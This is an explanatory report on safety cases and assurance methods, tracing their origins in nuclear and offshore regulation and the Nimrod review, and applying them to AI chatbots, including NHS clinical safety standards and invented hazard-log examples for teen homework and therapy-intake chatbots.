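# Safety Cases and Assurance Methods for AI Products That Can Harm Their Users

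## What a safety case is and what its terms mean

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The people who build or run a hazardous system write one, and a regulator or independent reviewer examines it before the system goes into service. British engineers developed the method for nuclear plants and later applied it to oil platforms, railways, military aircraft and medical equipment. In the last few years, researchers, governments and AI companies have begun adapting it to AI systems. It could now be used for chatbots that teenagers turn to for help with homework and sometimes with personal problems.

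Safety cases are hard to apply to chatbots because makers cannot list everything a chatbot may write, and much of the harm it can do is psychological. How much of the industrial method works for chatbots depends on its details, beginning with the definition of a safety case.

Many engineers still use the definition in Kelly's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003), in which a safety case sets out a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. Kelly includes "acceptably" because nobody can achieve absolute safety, so the writer has to judge the system against some notion of tolerable risk. The argument also has to specify a context because almost anything becomes dangerous if misused. For example, Kelly notes that nobody can argue that an ordinary house-brick is safe without specifying where it is and what people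 are doing with it.

In Kelly's experience as a reviewer, the part of a safety case that practitioners most often neglected was the argument. Companies submitted hundreds of pages of failure analysis without explaining how it bore on safety. A document titled "Safety Case" may therefore not be one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction. It requires a claim about an outcome, namely that the remaining risk is low enough, so a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practices does not qualify. "We tested the chatbot with the best available methods" describes a process. It may be excellent evidence, but the system counts as unsafe until someone explains why passing those tests makes the product safe enough.

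A safety case is an assurance case whose top claim concerns safety. An assurance case's top claim may concern any property, such as security or fairness.

### From reactors to tower blocks

*Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) traces the roots of the safety case to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, while *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to 1965. Both dates fit the history of British nuclear regulation. A reactor at Windscale in north-west England caught fire in 1957, and the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, which assessed the safety of proposed plants, began work in 1959. The Nuclear Installations Act followed in 1965. According to *Licensing and regulatory control of thermal power reactors in the United Kingdom*, that Act and its 1969 successor required a site licence to build or run a reactor, and the government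 could attach conditions to the licence. One such condition today requires the licence holder to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

The method became much more widely known after Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, exploded and burned in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators argue explicitly for the safety of each installation. *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992) describes the work of turning his recommendations into the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations. Operators finished putting the regime in place in November 1995, according to *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996). Kelly observes that before both Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail crash, designers and operators had failed to show that they had thought about safety systematically,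 even though both industries had safety standards and had not ignored safety altogether.

Railways and defence adopted the method, and it has spread to medical devices. According to a summary from the medical society AmSECT, British law has also required safety cases for high-rise residential buildings since October 2023, in response to the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people. Self-driving cars were an early AI product with safety cases, and Buhl and colleagues cite them as a precedent for other AI systems. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) lists UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, among the industry standards that promote assurance cases.

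### Goals in place of lists

Safety cases belong to a style of regulation called goal-setting, in which the regulator states what the operator must achieve and the operator has to argue that its own design achieves it. In the older, prescriptive style, the regulator lists specific requirements, such as a thickness of steel or a type of valve, and the operator claims safety by meeting them. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses goal-setting. Its 2022 guide, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases*, leaves the format and level of detail to the operator but sets out what the case should address, including every hazard and the reasons why the remaining risk is tolerable.

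Kelly describes a prescriptive rule as a third party's expression of a safety argument. Whoever wrote the rule reasoned that products built to it would be safe enough, and a maker who complies relies on that reasoning. This works well for products similar to those the rule-writer had in mind, but badly for new ones. For this reason, Buhl and colleagues count flexibility among the main advantages of safety cases for AI, where a fixed list of tests may be out of date within months.

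This flexibility makes the reviewer's job harder, because an inspector who could otherwise check a valve against a list must instead tell whether a 500-page argument is good or bad. Buhl and colleagues name the shortage of that skill as an obstacle to using safety cases for AI. In practice, regulators mix the two approaches. Nuclear inspectors, for example, also expect the argument to show conformity with established design codes and to justify any departure from good practice.

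### Harm, hazard and risk, with a kettle

An electric kettle can illustrate how the basic terms differ. *Harm* is injury or damage to a person, such as a scald from the kettle. Safety engineers have traditionally counted physical injury and environmental damage as harm, and Feakins and colleagues note that engineers increasingly count some psychological harm as well.

A *hazard* is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. A lid that comes loose when a kettle is full of boiling water is a hazard, though it causes harm only if someone tilts the kettle over a hand. *Risk* combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity, so the same hazard can carry different risks. The same loose lid might cause one mild scald per million kettles of one size and fifty severe scalds per million of another.

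The maker's first duty is to remove the hazard. But a kettle has to boil water, so its maker can usually only reduce the risk, by making scalds rarer (with a lid that locks) or milder (with a smaller kettle). The risk that remains after these safeguards is the *residual risk*. An *acceptance criterion* sets how much residual risk is tolerable, for instance no more than 15 serious scalds per million kettles sold. Engineers keep a running record of hazards, causes, safeguards and ratings, called a *hazard log*.

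British law adds a second test. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 obliges employers to reduce risks to workers and other people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the Office for Nuclear Regulation treats this as the same demand as reducing them to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Allison (1995) explained the phrase to chemical engineers in plain terms: "reasonable" means that cost counts, and the greater the risk, the more an employer should expect to spend. The employer may stop only where the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. As an inequality, with *C* for the cost of a measure and *B* for the value of the harm it prevents, the employer may decline the measure only if

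*C* > *d* × *B*,

where *d* is a factor larger than 1. The law gives no fixed value for *d*.

Suppose a maker expects to sell a million kettles and expects them to cause 30 serious scalds. A locking lid costs 40 pence per kettle, or £400,000 in all, and prevents 20 of the scalds. If preventing a serious scald is worth £100,000, the lid's benefit is worth £2 million, five times its cost, so the maker must fit it. The remaining ten scalds meet the acceptance criterion of at most 15.

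ALARP requires the maker to consider reducing the risk further, even though the kettles already meet the criterion. A double-walled body would prevent five more scalds, a benefit valued at £500,000. At £15 a kettle, it would cost £15 million, 30 times the benefit, and the maker could reasonably refuse. At 75 pence a kettle, it would cost £750,000, which is more than the benefit but not grossly more, so the maker would probably have to fit it.

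The calculation requires a rough estimate of how many scalds each measure prevents. A kettle maker can get this from hospital records and laboratory tests. A chatbot company has much less evidence for estimating how much psychological harm a measure prevents, and an ALARP claim without such an estimate relies on judgement.

### An argument for a homework chatbot

Engineers often diagram safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a graphical language developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its inventors drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s described how everyday arguments move from data to a claim through a "warrant", the reason the data support the claim. Toulmin's model also allows for exceptions, which matters because most safety arguments can show only that their conclusion is probable. The reference text for the notation is the *Goal Structuring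 Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British network of engineers.

The table sets out a small invented argument in GSN for a chatbot that helps pupils aged 13 to 17 with homework.

| Label | Element and shape | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal (rectangle): the top claim | The homework chatbot is acceptably safe for pupils aged 13 to 17 doing schoolwork at home. |
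| C1 | Context (rounded box) | The claim covers version 3, text only, on accounts that have passed an age check. |
| C2 | Context | "Acceptably safe" means that every hazard in the hazard log meets its acceptance criterion and is ALARP. |
| S1 | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argue over each hazard in the log. |
| A1 | Assumption (oval marked A) | The log contains every credible hazard. |
| G2 | Goal: sub-claim | The chatbot does not give pupils instructions for self-harm or dangerous experiments. |
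| G3 | Goal: sub-claim | When a pupil shows signs of serious distress, the chatbot directs the pupil to human help. |
| G4 | Goal: sub-claim | The chatbot does not take part in sexual or romantic conversation with pupils. |
| Sn1 | Solution (circle): evidence for G2 | Results of 5,000 test requests for dangerous instructions |
| Sn2 | Solution: evidence for G3 | Psychologists' ratings of 400 test conversations, none longer than ten messages |
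| Sn3 | Solution: evidence for G4 | Review of 2,000 conversations from a school trial |

Kelly's six-step method produces this structure from the top down. The writer states a claim (G1) and defines its terms (C1 and C2), then chooses a strategy (S1) and records its assumption (A1). The strategy divides the claim into sub-claims, and the writer repeats the cycle on each until a claim is specific enough for evidence to support it directly. GSN has a sixth element, the *justification* (an oval marked J), which explains why a claim or strategy is a sensible choice.

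Two kinds of arrow join the elements. Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by" and run from G1 through S1 to the three sub-claims and on to their evidence. Arrows with hollow heads mean "in the context of" and connect C1, C2 and A1 to the parts they qualify. The arrows must not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. The diagram represents the claim that if G2, G3 and G4 are all true, G1 is true.

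A reviewer then notices that many pupils in the school trial exchanged 200 messages with the chatbot in one sitting, whereas the psychologists rated conversations of ten messages or fewer. A chatbot that reliably points a distressed pupil to a counsellor in a short exchange may stop doing so in a long one. This is a *defeater*, a reason to doubt part of the argument. The psychologists' report is still accurate, but the step from Sn2 to G3 is flawed. The reviewer draws a dashed arrow from the challenge to that step, and the team puts a cross on the step once the challenge holds. SCSC warn that people easily challenge the evidence itself when they should challenge its use in the argument.

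G3 now has no support, and neither does G1, because G1 needs all three sub-claims. G1 may still be true. Engineers call this type of challenge *undercutting*. A *rebutting* challenge would provide evidence that G3 is false, such as a transcript in which a pupil wrote about wanting to die and the chatbot carried on with the algebra.

The company could repeat the ratings on conversations of 200 messages, or it could cap each session at ten messages and rewrite the safety case's context to match. Another thousand ten-message tests would not show how the product behaves in longer conversations.

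A1 warrants more doubt than any other entry in the table. A hazard missing from the log never gets a sub-claim, and the diagram looks complete without it. Here the log apparently has no entry for pupils who come to depend on the chatbot and withdraw from their friends. Engineers have methods for finding hazards, such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which they use to look for unsafe commands and missing feedback between the parts of a system. GSN does not replace these methods, and SCSC state that using the notation does not establish the truth of the argument.

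### The same words in different trades

At least three professions would work on the homework chatbot, and they use "safety" differently. To a safety engineer, a product is safe if the risk of harm from any cause is tolerable in a defined use. AI researchers who write about safety cases have mostly meant avoiding catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues cite an influential definition of catastrophic harm that starts at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and point out that this threshold excludes the psychological harm a model can do by flattering its users. A chatbot that harmed a hundred teenagers would fall far below it. On online platforms, "trust and safety" is the department that deals with harassment, grooming and illegal material. Its staff typically check whether a message or an account breaks the platform's rules, but a chatbot can follow every rule about forbidden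 content and still fail G3.

"Assurance" is similarly confusing. In "assurance case" it means justified confidence in a claim, while "age assurance" refers to the ways of checking or estimating a user's age. Both senses matter at C1 in the homework example. If eleven-year-olds routinely get through the age check, the argument does not cover them, however good its tests were.

People also mistake several related documents for safety cases. A *risk assessment* identifies hazards and rates their risks, and a safety case builds on its findings. The British Ministry of Defence names the two separately in *JSP 815 Element 4 Risk assessments and safety cases* (2024). An *audit* examines whether an organisation does what it should or what it says it does, and a company can pass one by faithfully following an inadequate plan. A *system card* is an AI developer's published report on a model, typically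 covering its tests, known risks and safeguards. Feakins and colleagues see system cards as an implicit record of which risks were reduced and which were accepted. Turning a system card into a safety case would require adding a top claim for a defined use, an acceptance criterion, and the reasoning that connects the test results to both.

The term "safety case" has two meanings. AI developers and the researchers around them tend to mean an argument for releasing a model, whereas engineers mean a *through-life* argument, which the maker begins with the first design and maintains until the product is withdrawn. Feakins and colleagues regard this as the most serious gap between the two communities. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and that the final tests check only some of those decisions.

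### Nimrod

The safety case for RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft of 1960s design, was finished in 2005. On 2 September 2006 the aircraft caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a bay without automatic fire suppression.

Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, and Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he said that the ministry had outsourced the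 work entirely to the original manufacturers. No one who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and few there knew that the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session with 40 per cent of the risks still open or badly mitigated, including the fatal one.

Haddon-Cave charged that military safety cases in general had produced a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. They were long and obscure, they gave trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process behind them but seldom the substance. He also called them self-fulfilling, because the people writing them set out to argue that the aircraft was safe and never seriously asked how it might not be. He did not think GSN had helped. He had seen diagrams yards long, and he warned of the "false comfort" that such complexity gives.

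Lord Cullen, whose Piper Alpha report had done much to spread safety cases, had already heard many of the same complaints about railway safety cases when he later chaired the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One complaint was that consultants wrote them to satisfy the regulations. A former railway inspector testified that auditors followed paper trails and rarely asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

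Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" when properly used. The review recommended writing them in-house, with the people who operate the equipment, and renaming them "risk cases" as a reminder that their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. Haddon-Cave later told Oil & Gas UK's conference that the government had accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations. However, Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered the change to "risk cases" and rejected it. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual for people who write safety cases for military aircraft, still uses the old term and has a chapter on the pitfalls.

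Some critics doubt that better habits are enough. The best known is Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she questioned the method as a basis for approving dangerous systems and claimed that some industries with safety cases had seen "much higher accident rates, such as offshore oil exploration and production". *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* called this a "bold statement". Leveson's claim is weak evidence against the method, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any regime and a comparison between industries cannot separate the effect of the method from the danger of the work. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is also little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

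*Confirmation bias* is a harder criticism to answer. People who set out to support a conclusion look for evidence in its favour and discount the rest, and the author of a safety case, by definition, sets out to support a conclusion. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reviews research on the problem and reports that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

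*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the engineers' most detailed reply. Hawkins, who works at York, accepts that the charges of bias and paperwork describe common practice. He also accepts a third charge, that companies write the safety case after the design is finished, too late to affect it. He proposes changing the working process, which requires no new notation. After each level of the argument, the writers must stop, challenge what they have just written, and deal with every serious objection before continuing. They can show that an objection is mistaken, change the design or the argument, or supply grounds for confidence in a doubtful document. If a doubt can be settled only once the system is in use, they can require evidence from operators or set up monitoring.

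Hawkins works through the example of an insulin pump whose hazard log lists three hazards: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. The authors then challenge their own argument. Users might modify the pump, but the team replies that tests have shown it to be tamper-proof. Users might ignore the instructions, so the argument now needs training records and checks on pumps in use. The log might also be incomplete, and the team finds that it omits allergic reactions to the pump's materials, which earlier pumps had caused. The team adds this hazard to the log and a fourth sub-claim to the argument, and arranges for users to report any other hazards. The authors record every challenge, including the ones they rebutted, so that later readers can see what they considered.

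The pump example illustrates the procedure but does not test it, so it cannot show how much bias the procedure removes. The procedure also makes the developers the first critics of their own work. Hawkins adds an independent review for that reason, but the first challenges still come from developers who would like the product to ship.

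## Clinical safety cases for health chatbots in the NHS

The National Health Service (NHS) in England asks for two safety cases for most software that affects patients' care. The company that makes the software writes one under the DCB0129 standard, and the hospital, surgery or other organisation that uses it writes another under DCB0160. (DCB stands for Data Coordination Board, which issued the standards.) The first versions date from 2009 and the current ones from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Both standards deal only with harm to patients and leave privacy, cost and legal liability to other rules.

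### From hazard workshop to safety case report

NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes nearly the same process for makers and deployers. Each appoints a *clinical safety officer*, a senior clinician with a current professional registration and training in risk management. The officer runs or oversees the work and reviews the evidence that the team has dealt with each risk. Appointing a clinician partly meets Haddon-Cave's call to involve the people who use the equipment, but it does not make the officer independent, since the maker chooses its own.

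The team writes a *clinical risk management plan*, which sets out who will do the work and how much risk the team will accept. It then holds a hazard workshop, where people go through the product's functions one at a time and ask how each could hurt a patient. NHS England lists several techniques for this. In the structured what-if technique, the group works through prompts such as "what if the patient stops answering halfway?" The group can also draw a fishbone diagram, which starts from a problem and shows its possible causes as branches.

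The team scores each hazard and enters it in the hazard log. The *clinical safety case report* then sets out the argument and summarises the evidence. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study protocol for an AI tool in ambulance control, notes that the argument is usually based on risk, not on compliance with technical standards.

A chatbot's maker cannot carry out some safeguards itself, such as making sure that a nurse reads an alert the chatbot sends. Shahidipour (2026) explains to NHS buyers in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* that the maker must therefore tell the deployer which safeguards it is passing on and hand over its safety case report. The deployer puts those safeguards in place and looks for new hazards in its own setting, such as a clinic that closes at weekends. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital Health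 Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that one DCB0129 report can serve every customer, but each customer needs its own DCB0160 assessment.

The NHS process is, at least in principle, a through-life safety case, because safety work continues after launch. Staff keep a log of safety incidents, reassess risks as they come to light, and report serious problems to the manufacturer and to a national NHS database.

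### Scoring a missed disclosure

Teams rate each hazard on a matrix of likelihood and consequence. The version below comes from the safety case report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, a specification for shared care records.

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
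| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The consequence scale includes psychological harm, which makes it more useful for chatbots than many industrial scales. Severe psychological trauma counts as Considerable if it affects one patient and Major if it affects several. One death counts as Major, and several deaths count as Catastrophic.

Scores of 4 and 5 are unacceptable, and the team must reduce them. A score of 3 is undesirable and acceptable only if further reduction is impractical. A score of 2 is tolerable if the cost of further reduction outweighs the benefit. This is less strict than the "grossly disproportionate" test for the kettle in the previous section. A score of 1 needs no action.

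The following hazard log entry, including its figures, is invented for illustration. The product is a chatbot that questions patients before their first appointment for talking therapy. The deployer is an NHS trust, an organisation that runs hospitals or mental health services in an area.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The chatbot fails to pass on a patient's disclosure of suicidal intent |
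| Possible harm | The patient dies by suicide before a clinician makes contact (Major) |
| Causes | The patient uses indirect wording, or a language the chatbot handles badly; the patient leaves halfway and the chatbot discards the conversation; the alert goes to an inbox that nobody watches |
| Maker's safeguards | A direct question to every patient about suicidal thoughts; a second AI model that scans every message; automatic saving of unfinished conversations; crisis numbers on every screen |
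| Safeguards passed to the trust | A clinician reads every transcript within a day; staff watch the alert inbox at weekends |
| Score with no safeguards | High × Major = 4 |
| Score with the maker's safeguards | Medium × Major = 3 |
| Score with both sets of safeguards | Low × Major = 3 |

Suppose 20,000 patients use the chatbot each year and 1,200 of them disclose suicidal intent. Without safeguards, one in ten of these disclosures, or 120 a year, fails to get through. If one missed disclosure in 100 leads to a death that prompt contact would have prevented, the trust should expect 120 × 0.01 = 1.2 deaths a year. The chance of at least one death in a year is then 1 − *e*^(−1.2), or about 70 per cent, which the team rates High.

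The maker's safeguards cut the misses to one in 50, or 24 a year. Expected deaths fall to 0.24 and the chance of at least one death to about 21 per cent, which the team rates Medium. The trust's clinicians then catch 20 of those 24. That leaves four misses, 0.04 expected deaths and a chance of at least one death of about 4 per cent, which the team rates Low.

The trust's safeguards prevent five out of six remaining deaths, yet the score stays at 3 because Medium and Low give the same result in the Major column. A manager who looked only at the scores might conclude that reading the transcripts wasted clinicians' time. The hazard log also needs to include the estimates behind the score.

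With a score of 3, the safety officer must also argue that the trust cannot practicably do more. The trust could telephone every patient on the day of referral, but it probably bought an intake chatbot because it lacks the staff for those calls, so the argument soon becomes about cost.

The choice of what to count matters even more. The NHS defines the likelihood categories in words (Low means that the event "could occur but in the great majority of occasions will not") and doesn't specify a period or number of patients. If the team rates each missed disclosure separately, a one-in-100 chance of death is arguably Low, and the hazard scores 3 before anyone adds a safeguard. If the maker counts across 50 trusts of the same size, it should expect two deaths a year even with every safeguard working. Several deaths count as Catastrophic, and the chance of two or more in a year is about 59 per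 cent, so the hazard scores 5. The same chatbot with the same safeguards can therefore be rated undesirable or unacceptable, depending on whether the risk is counted per missed disclosure or per year across all the trusts, and a reviewer should ask which was used before looking at the score.

### A trust that adopted an intake chatbot

In the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Using an AI Chatbot to ease staff shortages and improve patient care* (2024), a project manager at an unnamed trust explains that the talking-therapy team had too few staff for its referrals and that clinicians were spending much of the first appointment on fact-finding. Neighbouring trusts already had chatbots that asked many of the same questions and used the patient's answers to choose the next one. The trust decided to adopt one to collect this information before the first appointment, and left all clinical decisions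 to its staff.

The trust's digital team sent one questionnaire to the clinicians who wanted the chatbot, asking what they needed it for, and another to the developer, asking about security and compliance with standards. It relied heavily on the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a standard NHS form that covers clinical safety among other subjects. The team also checked whether the chatbot was a medical device and asked for the developer's plans for future updates, because an update can change that status. Two senior groups made the final decision. The project manager said the trust would lose interest in a supplier that would not fill in the form.

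The purchase was careful, but the case study mostly covers the developer's documents. The project manager says that a good developer will have a safety case and a hazard log, but does not mention a DCB0160 assessment by the trust, in which it would have to decide who reads the alerts and how quickly. The case study also gives no hazard scores or results for patients, so readers cannot tell whether the chatbot missed any disclosures. The same service, the AI and Digital Regulations Service, tells adopters in *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* to do their own clinical risk assessment and to turn down technology that does not meet the standards.

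Outsiders have trouble checking the safety argument for any particular mental health chatbot. Makers must give their safety case reports to the organisations that deploy their products, but the duty Shahidipour describes does not require them to share the reports with patients or the public.

### When a chatbot is a medical device

Some mental health chatbots also fall under medical-device law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces that law in Britain, says in *Digital Mental Health Technology* that software is likely to be a medical device if it has a medical purpose and "high functionality". Software has high functionality if it does more than store, pass on or display information or make a calculation that the user can easily check. Anything that processes information with AI has high functionality. This includes a generative chatbot that only takes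 a new user's name, date of birth and symptoms, but not a fixed sign-in form.

Whether an AI chatbot counts as a medical device depends on whether it has a medical purpose. The MHRA looks for a clinical task, such as diagnosis, triage, monitoring or treatment, directed at a condition or symptoms serious enough to be clinically relevant. It lists "AI therapist" as an example of treatment. A product for poor sleep has no medical purpose if its maker offers it only for mild, everyday problems, but it acquires one if the maker adds that better sleep can prevent depression. An app labelled "wellbeing" can still have a medical purpose. If the maker's social media posts suggest that the app lowers the risk of depression, or family doctors regularly recommend it to patients with moderate depression, the maker must either treat it as a device or stop those claims and uses. The MHRA also treats use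 within an NHS service as a sign that a product is for people with clinical symptoms.

Software that only handles administration, such as booking appointments, has no medical purpose. A fact-gathering chatbot that makes no clinical decisions may still have one, because the MHRA's examples of clinical tasks include screening, detecting, flagging and prioritising. In the invented hazard log, the second AI model scans patients' messages for suicidal intent so that staff can contact those patients first, which would probably make the chatbot a medical device. This scan is the maker's main safeguard, but it brings heavier rules, so a company that wants to avoid those rules has a reason to leave it out. Makers of devices in the lowest risk class certify themselves and register with the MHRA, while those in higher classes also need approval from an outside body.

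Device makers usually manage risk under ISO 14971, an international standard that requires them to identify hazards, evaluate and control the risks, and record what remains. Shahidipour compares it with DCB0129 and finds differences that matter to a trust. ISO 14971 is broader in that it covers risks to users and the environment as well as patients. It requires a suitable clinician on the risk team but no clinical safety officer. The manufacturer owns the documents and must disclose residual risks in the instructions or labelling, but need not show the deployer the analysis behind them. Under DCB0129, however, the trust can demand the safety case report. A maker that has completed the ISO process must still meet DCB0129 where it applies, but can reuse much of the work.

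Sources disagree about which products DCB0129 covers. Shahidipour writes that it does not cover a standalone software device that is not part of a health IT system, even if the NHS uses it. An intake chatbot that writes to patients' records would be covered. A therapy app that patients download and that sends nothing to the clinic might not be. If it isn't, the trust recommending it would have no right to see a safety case. Oskrochi and colleagues, however, read the standards as covering both medical devices and other products.

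### What AI does to the evidence

Yvette Khozam, a pharmacist who leads on electronic prescribing at a London trust, argues in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) that the current standards rest on three assumptions that AI breaks: software behaves consistently, testing reveals all the risks, and real use matches the tests. The claim that the standards make the second assumption seems too strong, because teams that follow them keep incident logs and reassess risks after launch, which would be pointless if testing revealed everything.

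The first charge is more serious. A conventional program that handles an input correctly once will generally do so again, but a language model can respond differently to the same sentence on different occasions. One successful test therefore shows little, and the team has to estimate how often the model fails. If clinicians write 300 varied test disclosures and the intake chatbot catches every one, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the true miss rate at 3 in 300, or 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, the chatbot would miss 12 of 1,200 disclosures a year. The estimate holds only if the test messages resemble what patients really write, which is Khozam's third point.

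Updates make this worse. NHS England acknowledges that developers now change systems continuously in short cycles instead of building them once. Each change to the chatbot's model or instructions could alter the miss rate, and someone would have to rerun the 300 tests to measure it for the new version. The standards require makers to reassess a product after changes, but they lack an AI-specific rule for deciding which changes call for new tests, or how many tests are enough.

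*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes using the results of explainability methods as a different kind of evidence. These methods try to show which parts of an input influenced a model's output. Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, would add the results to the existing documents at five points, from the first hazard log to monitoring after launch. The proposal creates no new paperwork for safety officers, which is practical because they are already stretched.

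Gigiu gives the example of a simulated model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from vital signs and laboratory results. The developers apply SHAP, a method that calculates how much each input contributed to each prediction, and combine the results across many patients. They find that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and gives too little weight to lactate and breathing rate, so it might miss patients whose sepsis looks unusual. They log this as a hazard, add training data and retrain the model. They then run SHAP again and find a better balance, and they use a second method, LIME, to confirm that individual predictions fit the expected physiology. Clinicians review some contrasting cases, and the developers arrange regular checks for changes in how the model weighs its inputs.

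The example shows where the new evidence would go, but Gigiu reports no figures for missed cases before and after the retraining. Retraining can improve how a model weights its inputs without reducing the number of patients it misses.

The method could help with one component of the intake chatbot. If the maker uses a simple classifier to spot disclosures, SHAP might show that it relies mostly on words such as "suicide", which would parallel the sepsis finding. The team would then know to write more test messages with indirect disclosures, and would probably find misses it had not thought to look for.

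The generative part of the chatbot is much harder to check, because clinicians know that lactate should matter in sepsis but have no similar list of how much each word in a conversation should count. Gigiu suggests highlighting the words that most influenced an answer, tracing answers to their sources and summarising the model's written reasoning, but concedes that changing the model's instructions can alter its stated reasons without apparently changing its accuracy. A sensible explanation is therefore poor evidence that the chatbot will handle the next disclosure correctly.

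In practice, staff will tend to look at explanations for the patients whom the chatbot flags. A missed disclosure produces no alert, so nobody has a reason to ask for an explanation unless the trust also samples conversations that raised no alert. A clinician reading those conversations can simply count the misses, which is what the safety case needs. Gigiu treats explanations as supporting evidence alongside performance tests, and notes that nobody has tried the framework in a working NHS service. For a chatbot, explanations look most useful for finding causes in the hazard workshop, and of little use in justifying a score.

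### How many organisations comply

Oskrochi and colleagues investigated how often the two safety cases exist. In early 2025 they sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England, and 178 supplied at least some data, covering 14,747 deployments of digital products. Where organisations reported on safety documents, about 17 per cent of deployments had both, 13 per cent had one, and 70 per cent had neither. In the median organisation, about a quarter of products had both. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance, and 16 reported none.

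The organisations behind these figures evidently defined "digital product" differently, since one trust counted 1,115 and three counted only three each. A missing document does not prove that a product is dangerous or that nobody assessed it. But the researchers checked only whether reports existed, so even a safety case as flawed as the Nimrod's would have counted as compliant, and the figures may make the NHS look better than it is.

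The same researchers later examined the reasons, and BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* summarised their work in August 2026. Organisations had on average about one full-time clinical safety officer, and trusts had 1.3. The average trust in the first study reported 107 products, or roughly 80 for each full-time officer. The real ratio is probably worse, because most officers combined the role with other duties. Some organisations had given it to a medical director or chief nurse, who had little time for it. Many organisations also understood the standards poorly, and a few refused to answer the researchers on grounds meant for crime prevention or for health and safety.

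Nobody checks compliance centrally. NHS England reviews some suppliers' documents before authorising release (*Clinical Safety*), but each trust is responsible for its own deployments. The researchers want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes, to enforce compliance. They also propose assessing common products centrally and leaving only local risks to each organisation. This would avoid much repeated work, and a central assessor could count harm across all 50 trusts in the earlier example, which no single trust can do.

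### From "have regard" to "must comply"

The standards have less legal force than people in the NHS often suggest. NHS guidance calls them mandatory, but the law originally required health bodies only to "have regard to" them, which generally means taking them into account and having a good reason for any departure. Parliament has since strengthened the law. The duty for information standards became "must comply" from 7 July 2025, and since 5 February 2026 the law has allowed such duties to cover IT suppliers as well. Neither change applies to the 2018 versions. NHS England says that health bodies still need only have regard to those, and that future versions are likely to use the stronger powers.

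Work on new versions began in December 2024. Between January and July 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, safety officers and other experts. All 11 groups wanted to keep the requirements mandatory and concluded that no existing standard could replace the two. They widely supported a tiered system with stricter rules for riskier products. Every group named AI governance as an important gap, and participants also asked for better monitoring after launch and clearer consequences for organisations that do not comply.

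A public consultation followed from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards*. The 41 questions included whether the standards should cover medical devices, whether requirements should vary with risk, whether experienced people without a clinical registration should be able to become safety officers, and how far to inform patients and the public about the safety work.

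The survey covered AI less than the focus groups might have expected. Its only question about AI was whether the *implementation guidance* should extend to AI-enabled technology. That question was in an optional part of the survey, and NHS England told respondents that any changes to the standards themselves would probably come from answers to a different part. Respondents could still propose new AI requirements under a general question about what was missing. NHS England has promised a report on the responses and its plans for revision, but does not appear to have published it as of early December 2026. For now, a trust buying an AI chatbot works from the 2018 text.

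## Assurance cases for mental health apps used by students

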